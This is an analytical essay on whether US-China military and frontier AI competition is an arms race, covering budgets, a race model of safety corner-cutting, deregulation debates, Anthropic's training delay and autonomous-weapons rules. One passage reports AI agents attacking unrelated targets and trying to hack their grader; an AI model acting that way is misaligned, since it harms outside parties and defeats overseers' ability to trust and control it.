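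Part of the jump in 2026 is a change in bookkeeping. The requested increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests and develops drones and other unmanned systems, is 24,070%, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combined all the department's unmanned programmes for the first time, including training and maintenance. The money would also buy many drones that a person flies by remote control, with little or no AI on board.

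Congress also may not fund the full request. Only $1 billion of DAWG's $54.6 billion was in the base budget. The Pentagon hoped to get nearly all the rest through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that senators in charge of spending doubted that another such defence bill would pass. The Senate committee's bill then listed $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, about 0.6% of the total. That sum includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG, roughly thirteen times what the group received the year before. This growth is abnormal even after the cut, though it starts from a tiny budget.

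The 42% rise in the whole defence request would easily meet Wallace's standard if Congress approved it. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $1.07 trillion, which would remove most of the rise, though its bill leaves out nuclear weapons programmes and military construction. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the recommended amount as the largest annual sum in American history after inflation, but only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average. It names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats, which suggests a reaction to rivals, but the committee also wanted to replenish low munitions stocks and speed up procurement.

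Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on at least two sides, and the figures for China are poor. China doesn't publish a budget for military AI. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2% in 2025 before inflation, which is between Wallace's normal and arms-race ranges, but many foreign analysts think the real total is higher. Without reliable figures, others make claims that serve their own interests. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Palantir and Scale AI also pushed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Any growth that comes from lobbying belongs in Richardson's g, and Wallace would not count it.

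Scharre's fourth premise was sound when he wrote it. By late 2026, it is doubtful for American drones and autonomous systems, and nobody outside the Chinese government can properly test it for China.

### The case for the label

Supporters of the "arms race" label have better evidence of rivalry than of abnormal spending. Governments often describe themselves as racing. President Vladimir Putin declared in 2017 that the country that leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, as CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) recounts. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". The US Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. These statements show that leaders see rivals, but leaders can make them without buying any weapons.

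Export controls are stronger evidence of an arms race because they cost the country imposing them money. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing their military uses, and American firms have lost business as a result. China has put more money into its own chip industry and restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. These measures form a cycle of action and reaction, but most of them are industrial policy, and they aim to slow the rival down, whereas in an arms race each side builds up its own forces. Washington has also relaxed the controls at times. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which would be an odd decision if his government believed it was in an arms race over AI.

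The Pentagon's Replicator programme fits the definition better. Defense One (2026) describes it as a plan, announced in 2023, to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China, so its purpose was plainly reactive. By 2025 the programme was struggling to get steady funding, and the Pentagon dissolved it into DAWG late that year. The very large request came afterwards, and Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained it to DefenseScoop by pointing to drone fighting in Ukraine. Learning from that war looks more like parallel modernisation than a response to Chinese purchases, though the two motives can coexist.

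The war in Ukraine clearly shows each side reacting to the other. Each jammed the other's radio-controlled drones, so both began to guide drones through fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect, or to add software that keeps a drone on its target after the signal is lost. Israeli journalists reported in 2024 that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to mark thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. A US official said that year that American forces had used computer vision to help find targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The Israeli and American cases show that armies now use AI to choose targets, but not that one army adopted it because a rival had.

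Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars let states test military AI and that the tested methods then spread, partly through exchanges among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They judge it likely that this speeds up military competition, which could link smaller wars to a wider race, but they do not estimate the size of the effect.

One reply to the point that most AI is civilian is that the boundary between civil and military technology is blurring, which Chatham House (2026) attributes to a boom in defence and dual-use investment. If an army can use a commercial model with few changes, its budget understates what it has gained. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* (Eslami, Vieira and colleagues) accepts the "arms race" label partly because AI is entering command systems and military doctrine. But rivals could all adopt AI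 widely while modernising in parallel, so the paper's case would be stronger with evidence that they are adopting it in response to each other.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and frontier AI

The arms-race label is most plausible for autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine are rivals, they are building up fast, and each adapts to the other within weeks. But countries at war build up their forces anyway, and Wallace's growth rates are meant to identify races before a war. Scharre also noted in October 2025 that most drones in Ukraine were still remote-controlled, so the two countries have been racing mainly in drones and adding autonomy piecemeal. Between the United States and China, the rivalry and the military purpose are clear, but the growth of American programs depends on Congress, and China's programs are mostly hidden. The two countries may be starting an arms race in autonomous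 weapons, but the public figures don't establish one.

Military decision support is software that sorts intelligence, suggests targets or drafts plans. Spending is a poor measure of competition here because a useful program can cost less than a single aircraft. Scharre suggests that armies could have an "arms race in speed", using the term in the looser sense that biologists apply to predators and prey evolving against each other. The best-known statement of this worry came from Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, who asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster but worse. Richardson's k would then apply to reaction times instead of budgets. This forecast is plausible but so far has little evidence behind it. Staff officers have more data than they can read, and they would want this software even if no rival had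 it. "Parallel modernisation" describes the present better than "arms race", though a security dilemma is likely to grow as the software gets faster.

Frontier AI is not an arms race in the strict sense, because companies pay for most of the work and sell most of the product to civilians. Investment has grown much faster than Wallace's rates, and both firms and governments watch their competitors closely. But as Scharre observes, adding private investment makes the totals larger and the word "arms" less accurate. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) propose the clumsy but accurate term "geopolitical innovation race". Their research group, PEASEC, explains that security and economic interests mix with a desire for status, and that governments rarely use the chances they have to cooperate across borders.

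Some critics object even to the word "race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, also rejects the idea of a single race, in an analysis covering chips, computing power and military AI. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that people are going fast and say they are racing, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds. Grace's objection concerns whether racing benefits those who do it, not whether anyone is racing. Two countries can be in a real arms race that leaves both worse off, and Richardson's equations contain no assumption that either side is acting wisely.

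The word "arms" would fit frontier AI if governments began to pay for the most capable models, direct their development and keep them mainly for military use. The effect of competition on safety does not depend on whether the competition is called an arms race, and neither does the criticism that talk of a race helps to create one.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Wallace's 1979 study covered 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

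The finding did not hold up well. Critics pointed out that Wallace had counted the world wars many times over, once for each pair of countries that fought. In 1983 Paul Diehl recounted the cases with a different measure of military build-up. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and ten of the 13 wars in his data began without such a build-up. Researchers remain divided. Later studies found links again in some sets of rivals, and Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl argued in 2011 that the effect depends on the rivalry in which the race takes place.

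It is hard to tell whether arms races cause wars, partly because states arm when they expect one. A build-up before a war may therefore be a symptom of the hostility that caused both. The Cold War also counts against the view that arms races generally end in war, because the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and never fought each other directly. Charles Glaser, a specialist on the security dilemma, drew a more useful distinction. He argued that arming can be a state's best choice when it faces a real threat, even if the rival responds, but that it is dangerous when restraint or arms control would have made the state safer.

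There is too little history to say which description fits military AI. Scharre told Rodriguez that he could see arguments both ways. Leaders who can't compare algorithms may disagree about who would win, and such overconfidence can start wars. But surveillance makes it harder to gather an army unseen, and drones have helped to keep the front in Ukraine almost static. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of highly general AI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars fought with AI make a great-power war more likely, but concede that the effect of faster military competition depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

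## What racing does to safety, and what follows from it

Competition can make AI less safe even without a war or military build-up. A team that skips some tests finishes sooner, and rivals who expect this have a reason to skip tests too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

### A model of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams never finish their AI, so it can do no harm.

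A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety level s, the second team has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which makes up for its lower capability. Winning that way is worth about s − d. The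 second team therefore stays behind as long as

s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader's safety level is d/e, up to a maximum of 1. The table uses a lead of 0.2, which is a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

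In the second row, the second team gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and about 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, staying behind would be worth 0.3 and overtaking about 0.4, so the leader would lose the race. The rows differ only in how the teams feel about each other, with the technology held the same.

The paper's odder result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues drew the teams' capabilities at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that ability counts for more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

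| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is in a close race knows that a small cut in safety could decide the outcome. Without any information about the race, a team has to weigh a definite loss of safety against a small chance that the cut will matter.

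Complete ignorance is always the safest case, but which of the other two is safer can vary. With μ = 0.5, e = 0.25 and two teams, the risk is 73% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more competitors. In this case, with μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

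These results are a problem for anyone who wants rival laboratories to publish their test scores. But Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs, and suggested that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium. "Information" in their model covers only how capable each team is, and the model doesn't include letting rivals check each other's precautions.

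The percentages are not forecasts. Real companies release a new model every few months, learn from each other's failures and can spend money to extend a lead, whereas the teams in the model run one race with fixed abilities, and the first failure is a disaster. The model also gives all teams the same level of enmity and caps e at 1, which leaves out anyone who would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Nor do all precautions slow a team down as the model assumes, since good security against theft can protect a lead. The direction of the effects still applies to the real world. A close race between hostile rivals gives the leader less room for caution, provided that caution takes time and winning matters a lot.

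### Go faster and regulate less

People who want a bigger lead and people who want less hostility can both cite this model. When enmity (e) is 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Halving the enmity while the lead stays at 0.2 has the same effect.

Supporters of speed usually argue that rivals will not stop. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, they more often claim that China would race whatever the United States did than defend racing even if it provokes China. They conclude that safety rules at home are a luxury. In Paris in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The House of Representatives voted that May for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban did not become law. Advertisements for it used the line "we can't let China get the upper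 hand", according to Lawfare.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. For that, the lead would have to last, the rules would have to slow companies down seriously, and the national security gained from speed would have to outweigh what the rules protect.

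Abiri disputes the first premise, reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Test scores also converge when both sides approach full marks, so the figure may overstate how fast China caught up. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Even a lead that short could be enough if AI systems can speed up AI research, because six months might then bring as much progress as several years at the ordinary pace. Abiri's objection is therefore strongest against people who promise lasting dominance.

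Whether regulation slows AI development depends on the rule. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Environmental rules, such as those on car emissions, are a rather distant comparison for AI. Publishing a safety plan would hardly slow an AI company down, but a compulsory wait before using a new model is designed to cause delay. Supporters of regulation who want rules in order to slow AI down can't also promise that the rules won't affect its speed.

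On security, Abiri expects deregulation first to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then to spread knowledge useful for biological weapons, and eventually to lead to the deployment of AI that nobody can control. Supporters of faster development could reply that foreign developers will release the same capabilities anyway. That is a fair objection to rules on knowledge already public, but a weaker one for a model that only one American company has, because lax security there would let others get a capability they lack.

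The best defence of speed is that a lead gives a developer time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up part of it to do more safety work at the critical moment. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued for speed using hypothetical probabilities. If things have an 80% chance of going well when a careful company builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, then the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 points if the careful company stops alone.

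The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support deregulation. In the model, the lead (d) is a difference in capability, so cutting precautions lowers safety (s) and leaves the lead unchanged. A government that wanted a larger lead to use for safety would fund research, guard its secrets or slow its rival, and then make sure someone used the lead that way. The case for deregulation also assumes that the careful company stays at 80% while it hurries. If the rival speeds up in response, the lead may not grow at all, and if hostility (e) rises as well, the leader's safety falls. At d = 0.2, a rise in e from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%.

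The American lead may also be too short to allow a long enough slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggested that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. By Amodei's estimate, the lead rarely exceeds a year, so giving up all of it would barely provide one extra year.

### Slow down together

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, start from the same fear of a rival but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a country racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. The first two dangers are familiar from older arms races, but if a country loses control of the AI, every country loses, including the one that came first.

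Their case holds only if racing reduces safety, the danger of losing control is serious, and the rival is willing to hold back.

The model supports the first of these, and so does common sense, since hurried people have less time for tests. Direct evidence is harder to find. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them, in an incident that also involved the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei called the economic damage minimal but thought that a more capable group with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He noted that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The OpenAI incident shows that a leading company can fail to control its systems, but it doesn't show that less competition would have prevented any of these incidents.

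How likely people are to lose control of AI is still disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none. They argue that the possible loss is so large that ignoring even a modest probability would be foolish. That is a good reason to spend heavily on safety, but it justifies slowing down only if doing so lowers the risk. Supporters of speed deny that it would if a less careful rival pulled ahead.

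Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public", and point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. However, a well-hidden programme would leave the same public record, and NBC News had reported by October 2025 that superintelligence had entered Chinese discussion. Still, the claim that China will race whatever happens needs its own evidence, and general distrust of Beijing isn't enough.

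They find several gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan too. China might attack before the United States finished, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States. The plan also requires a government that wants to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign of this in an administration that has announced a goal of "global AI dominance". The White House has since moved slightly in that direction. According to Amodei, its September 2026 accord with AI companies encouraged steps similar to placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

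Some of the most practical advice from Rendall and colleagues is to share AI safety methods, which doesn't depend on any agreement to slow down. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It gained from this because a Soviet accident would have harmed Americans too. Similarly, a country that finds a reliable way to make AI do what its developers intend has a selfish reason to give the method away. In the model, safety methods that are easy to adopt reduce what a team gains by going without them. But a technique for controlling AI may also make it more useful, and governments will be less willing to share a technique that does both.

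The two camps disagree mainly about whether China would respond to restraint by holding back too, and how long the necessary safety work would take. If China would hold back, racing loses a chance of safety for both countries. If it wouldn't, and a few months of extra work were enough, a country with a lead could reasonably keep going and use its lead to do that work at the end. But if the work takes several years, neither country can do it alone without falling behind. Lifland (2026) takes this last view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and concludes that getting the risk very low probably requires international coordination.

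### Can talk of a race start one?

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that even if nobody was racing, race talk could make dialogue harder and encourage people to neglect safety, and that it could help start a real race.

Such a prophecy would fulfil itself in steps. Americans say that China is racing, and the US government drops safety rules and restricts exports. Chinese officials see this and decide that they have to hurry. Americans then point to the Chinese effort as proof. Talk of a race would raise k in Richardson's equations, the strength of each side's reaction to the other, and e in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the enmity between the teams.

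The first half of this story is well supported. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The campaign against state AI laws closely followed this approach.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later work, *The most dangerous fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer reached a similar conclusion, but the two are not independent, since Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, is one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors.

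The second half of the claim, that race talk changes what China does, is mostly a prediction. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold. The effect of the talk would be hard to separate from the effect of the export controls it was used to justify, because losing access to advanced chips gave the Chinese government a reason to build its own whatever anyone in Washington said. To test the claim, a researcher would need Chinese documents that cite American rhetoric as a reason for speeding up, preferably from before the controls began. It is fair to say that race talk has weakened the case for safety rules in the United States, but until someone finds such documents, it is only plausible that it has made China go faster.

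AI companies have done much to spread the arms-race story. In a submission to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition". In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes this framing as valuable to American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. The companies' interest in the claim is a good reason to seek independent evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

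Researchers also spread the idea of an AI race, including those who fear one. Armstrong and colleagues described an "AI arms race" in 2013, when no government was running one. Talk of a race can also support the case for restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, which cited "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries as a reason to develop ways of slowing down together. Talk of a race therefore leads to deregulation only when combined with the claim that the other side can't be persuaded to stop.

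Amodei has used the idea in both ways. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for slower progress but rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had responded to the first essay by objecting that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf agreed that competition could make AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Scientific American reported a more cynical reading, in which Anthropic's warnings are a business strategy.

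### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how well it pursues what its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

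Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its computer model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. By that estimate, a week without pretraining postpones them by less than half a day. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic is still doing research and can keep improving its methods, so the training run that starts in January should be better than the one it would have started in November.

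Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates how much such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI).

| Step | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
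|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for fully automated AI research, with a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stressed that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. The estimates for waits assume that companies wait again with each new model while AI progress accelerates. Even then, the gains are small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the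 frontier*, compared the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

The case is a limited test of unilateral restraint. It shows that a leading company can give up some speed without waiting for a law or a treaty. Amodei hopes that others will follow such examples because good practices attract staff and customers, which the essay calls a "Race to the Top". A few days after the announcement, it was too early to tell whether anyone would. The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it appears. RogerDearnaley thought that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone, but evaluators working inside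 the company might be able to.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures how long the delay holds back dangerous capabilities, not how much safer the next model will be. Six weeks of security work could matter more than that figure suggests, because a thief who copied the weights of Anthropic's best model could wipe out most of a 6-to-12-month lead at once.

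## Competing rules for autonomous weapons and military AI

Anthropic could postpone its own model unilaterally, but few governments will give up a weapon that way because they expect their enemies to keep it. They have therefore spent twelve years in Geneva looking for a rule that would cover everyone. Some states want to ban autonomous weapons, while a larger number want to ban certain kinds and restrict the rest. Others think the existing law of war is enough, or prefer voluntary pledges. The United States has generally combined the last two views.

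### The four positions

About 30 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2020. Their main argument is that someone who kills ought to recognise the target as a human being and answer for the decision, and software can do neither. They also argue that a complete ban is easier to keep than a rule with exceptions, since a software update could quickly turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one. How much a ban would restrict militaries depends on its wording. In 2018 China said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as systems that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that learn on their own in ways people don't expect, which few militaries would want anyway. Stop Killer Robots now asks for a mixture of prohibitions and regulations, which is close to the next camp's position.

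The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the law of war, supports a two-tier approach. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. All others could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus carrying soldiers is also a lawful target, but unlike a tank, it may no longer be one when the weapon arrives, for example if it is then carrying schoolchildren. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's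 president repeated their call for binding rules in August 2026, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

The ICRC distinguishes between autonomous weapons that target people and those that target military objects such as tanks. But tanks have crews, who can also surrender, so the distinction works better as a way to reduce mistakes than as a statement about human dignity. Someone who objects to machines killing people at all should find it too weak.

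Russia leads the states that consider existing law sufficient. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military gain, and take precautions. It applies to every technology, so a weapon that cannot comply is already illegal. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing arguments for additional prohibitions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The delegate accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. India warned against stigmatising new technologies.

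Delegates in Geneva agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but they dispute whether its general duties are specific enough for a commander to work out how large an area a weapon may search, or for how long. If each state sets its own test of control, other states will struggle to show that it has failed that test. Austria's delegate similarly warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

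Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that militaries can adopt good practices now, while a treaty is still being debated. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy dates from 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. It covers all military AI, not only weapons, and calls for legal reviews, training, testing for well-defined uses and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first US version also promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version opened for endorsement omitted this. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar promise to each other in November 2024, which shows that rivals can sometimes agree to voluntary pledges.

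Support for a pledge can shrink quickly, as it did at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began. The United States and China both backed the call to action at The Hague in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did. The declaration asked signatories to affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, keep clear chains of command, and share information about national oversight where security allowed. If two of the leading military AI powers won't sign a pledge this mild, the speed and flexibility of pledges are a smaller advantage than their supporters hoped.

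### The objection that wars would become cheaper

Most of these proposals try to stop autonomous weapons from hitting the wrong target. Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues, in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), make a case against them that would hold even if they never did:

1. Governments pay a political price at home when their soldiers die.
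2. Machine learning already allows machines to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, without any superhuman AI.
3. A government that can send machines therefore pays less, at least at first, for starting a war.
4. Well-matched rivals will then fight more small conflicts, which may escalate, and strong states will face less protest at home when they attack weak ones.

They add that the weapons' military value could start an arms race and lead governments to put misguided security restrictions on AI research. They ask defence researchers to be open and cautious.

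The argument is plausible, but the war in Ukraine counts against a simple version of it. Both armies use huge numbers of drones and still suffer heavy casualties, so drones have so far supplemented soldiers more than replaced them. Cheap drones also help a defender increase an invader's losses. A similar argument would apply to body armour or cruise missiles, which also let a government fight with fewer losses, though autonomous weapons could reduce losses much further.

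If Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right that autonomous weapons make it easier for states to start wars, three of the four positions don't address the problem. Existing law governs how states conduct an attack, voluntary pledges mostly do the same, and the ICRC's proposal would let a state build a hundred thousand autonomous weapons for use against tanks. Only a ban or a limit on the number of weapons would address this problem.

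### Testing "meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It spread quickly, partly because it was hard to oppose and everyone could define it in their own way. The Pentagon preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that a commander might meet simply by deciding to launch. Delegates in Geneva settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Human Rights Watch (2025) called a related concept. The chair had asked delegations whether control must be direct. Italy's delegate described the text agreed by September 2026 as recognising control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", so it need not be direct.

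In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account of meaningful human control. A system is under such control if it responds to the reasons the responsible people would consider relevant, and if at least one person who understands it can properly answer for what it does. So having a person press a button is neither always necessary nor always enough. In practice, one can ask what that person knew, how much time they had, whether they could stop the attack, and how well they could foresee its effects.

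In automatic mode, the American Phalanx gun, which many navies use to defend ships, can find an incoming missile, track it and fire without a further order. A missile flying at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, arrives 20 seconds after radar detects it 14 kilometres away. A crew that had to confirm each target would have little of that time left for shooting. But the crew decides when to switch on automatic mode, the gun reacts only to fast objects in a small area around the ship, and the open sea contains few civilians. The crew makes the important decisions beforehand, and they are good ones as long as the surroundings stay as the crew expected, which doesn't always happen. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse Iraqi missiles, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

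A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. If an officer tells it to destroy tanks but does not choose which ones, it still counts as autonomous because, as the group's chair explained in a United Nations transcript, the system itself selects which tanks to attack.

Whether the officer controls this munition depends heavily on where it flies. Suppose its software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In an area with ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles, it would flag on average 9.5 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles, so about 1% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. With ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same software would flag on average 9.5 tanks and ten civilian vehicles, so slightly more than half would be civilian. An officer can predict the outcome fairly well if the search is limited to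 a small, recently observed area for twenty minutes, but not if the munition flies over a city for six hours. This is why the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS asked states to limit target types, duration, area and the number of attacks.

In the third case, a program produces a list of suspects and a person approves each name in a few seconds. The Israeli journalists who wrote about Lavender quoted an officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target, and their sources said the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If ten names on a list of 100 are wrong and the reviewer checks only that each target is a man, as the officer described, hardly any of the ten will come off the list. Even a careful reviewer may trust the program too much, a tendency known as automation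 bias.

| Case | Ban on attacks where no person approves the target | ICRC proposal | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Forbids it, unless the treaty makes an exception | Permits it, with limits | Permits it |
| Loitering munition looking for tanks | Forbids it | Permits it, with limits on area and time | Permits it only if the user can direct it at lawful targets and limit its effects |
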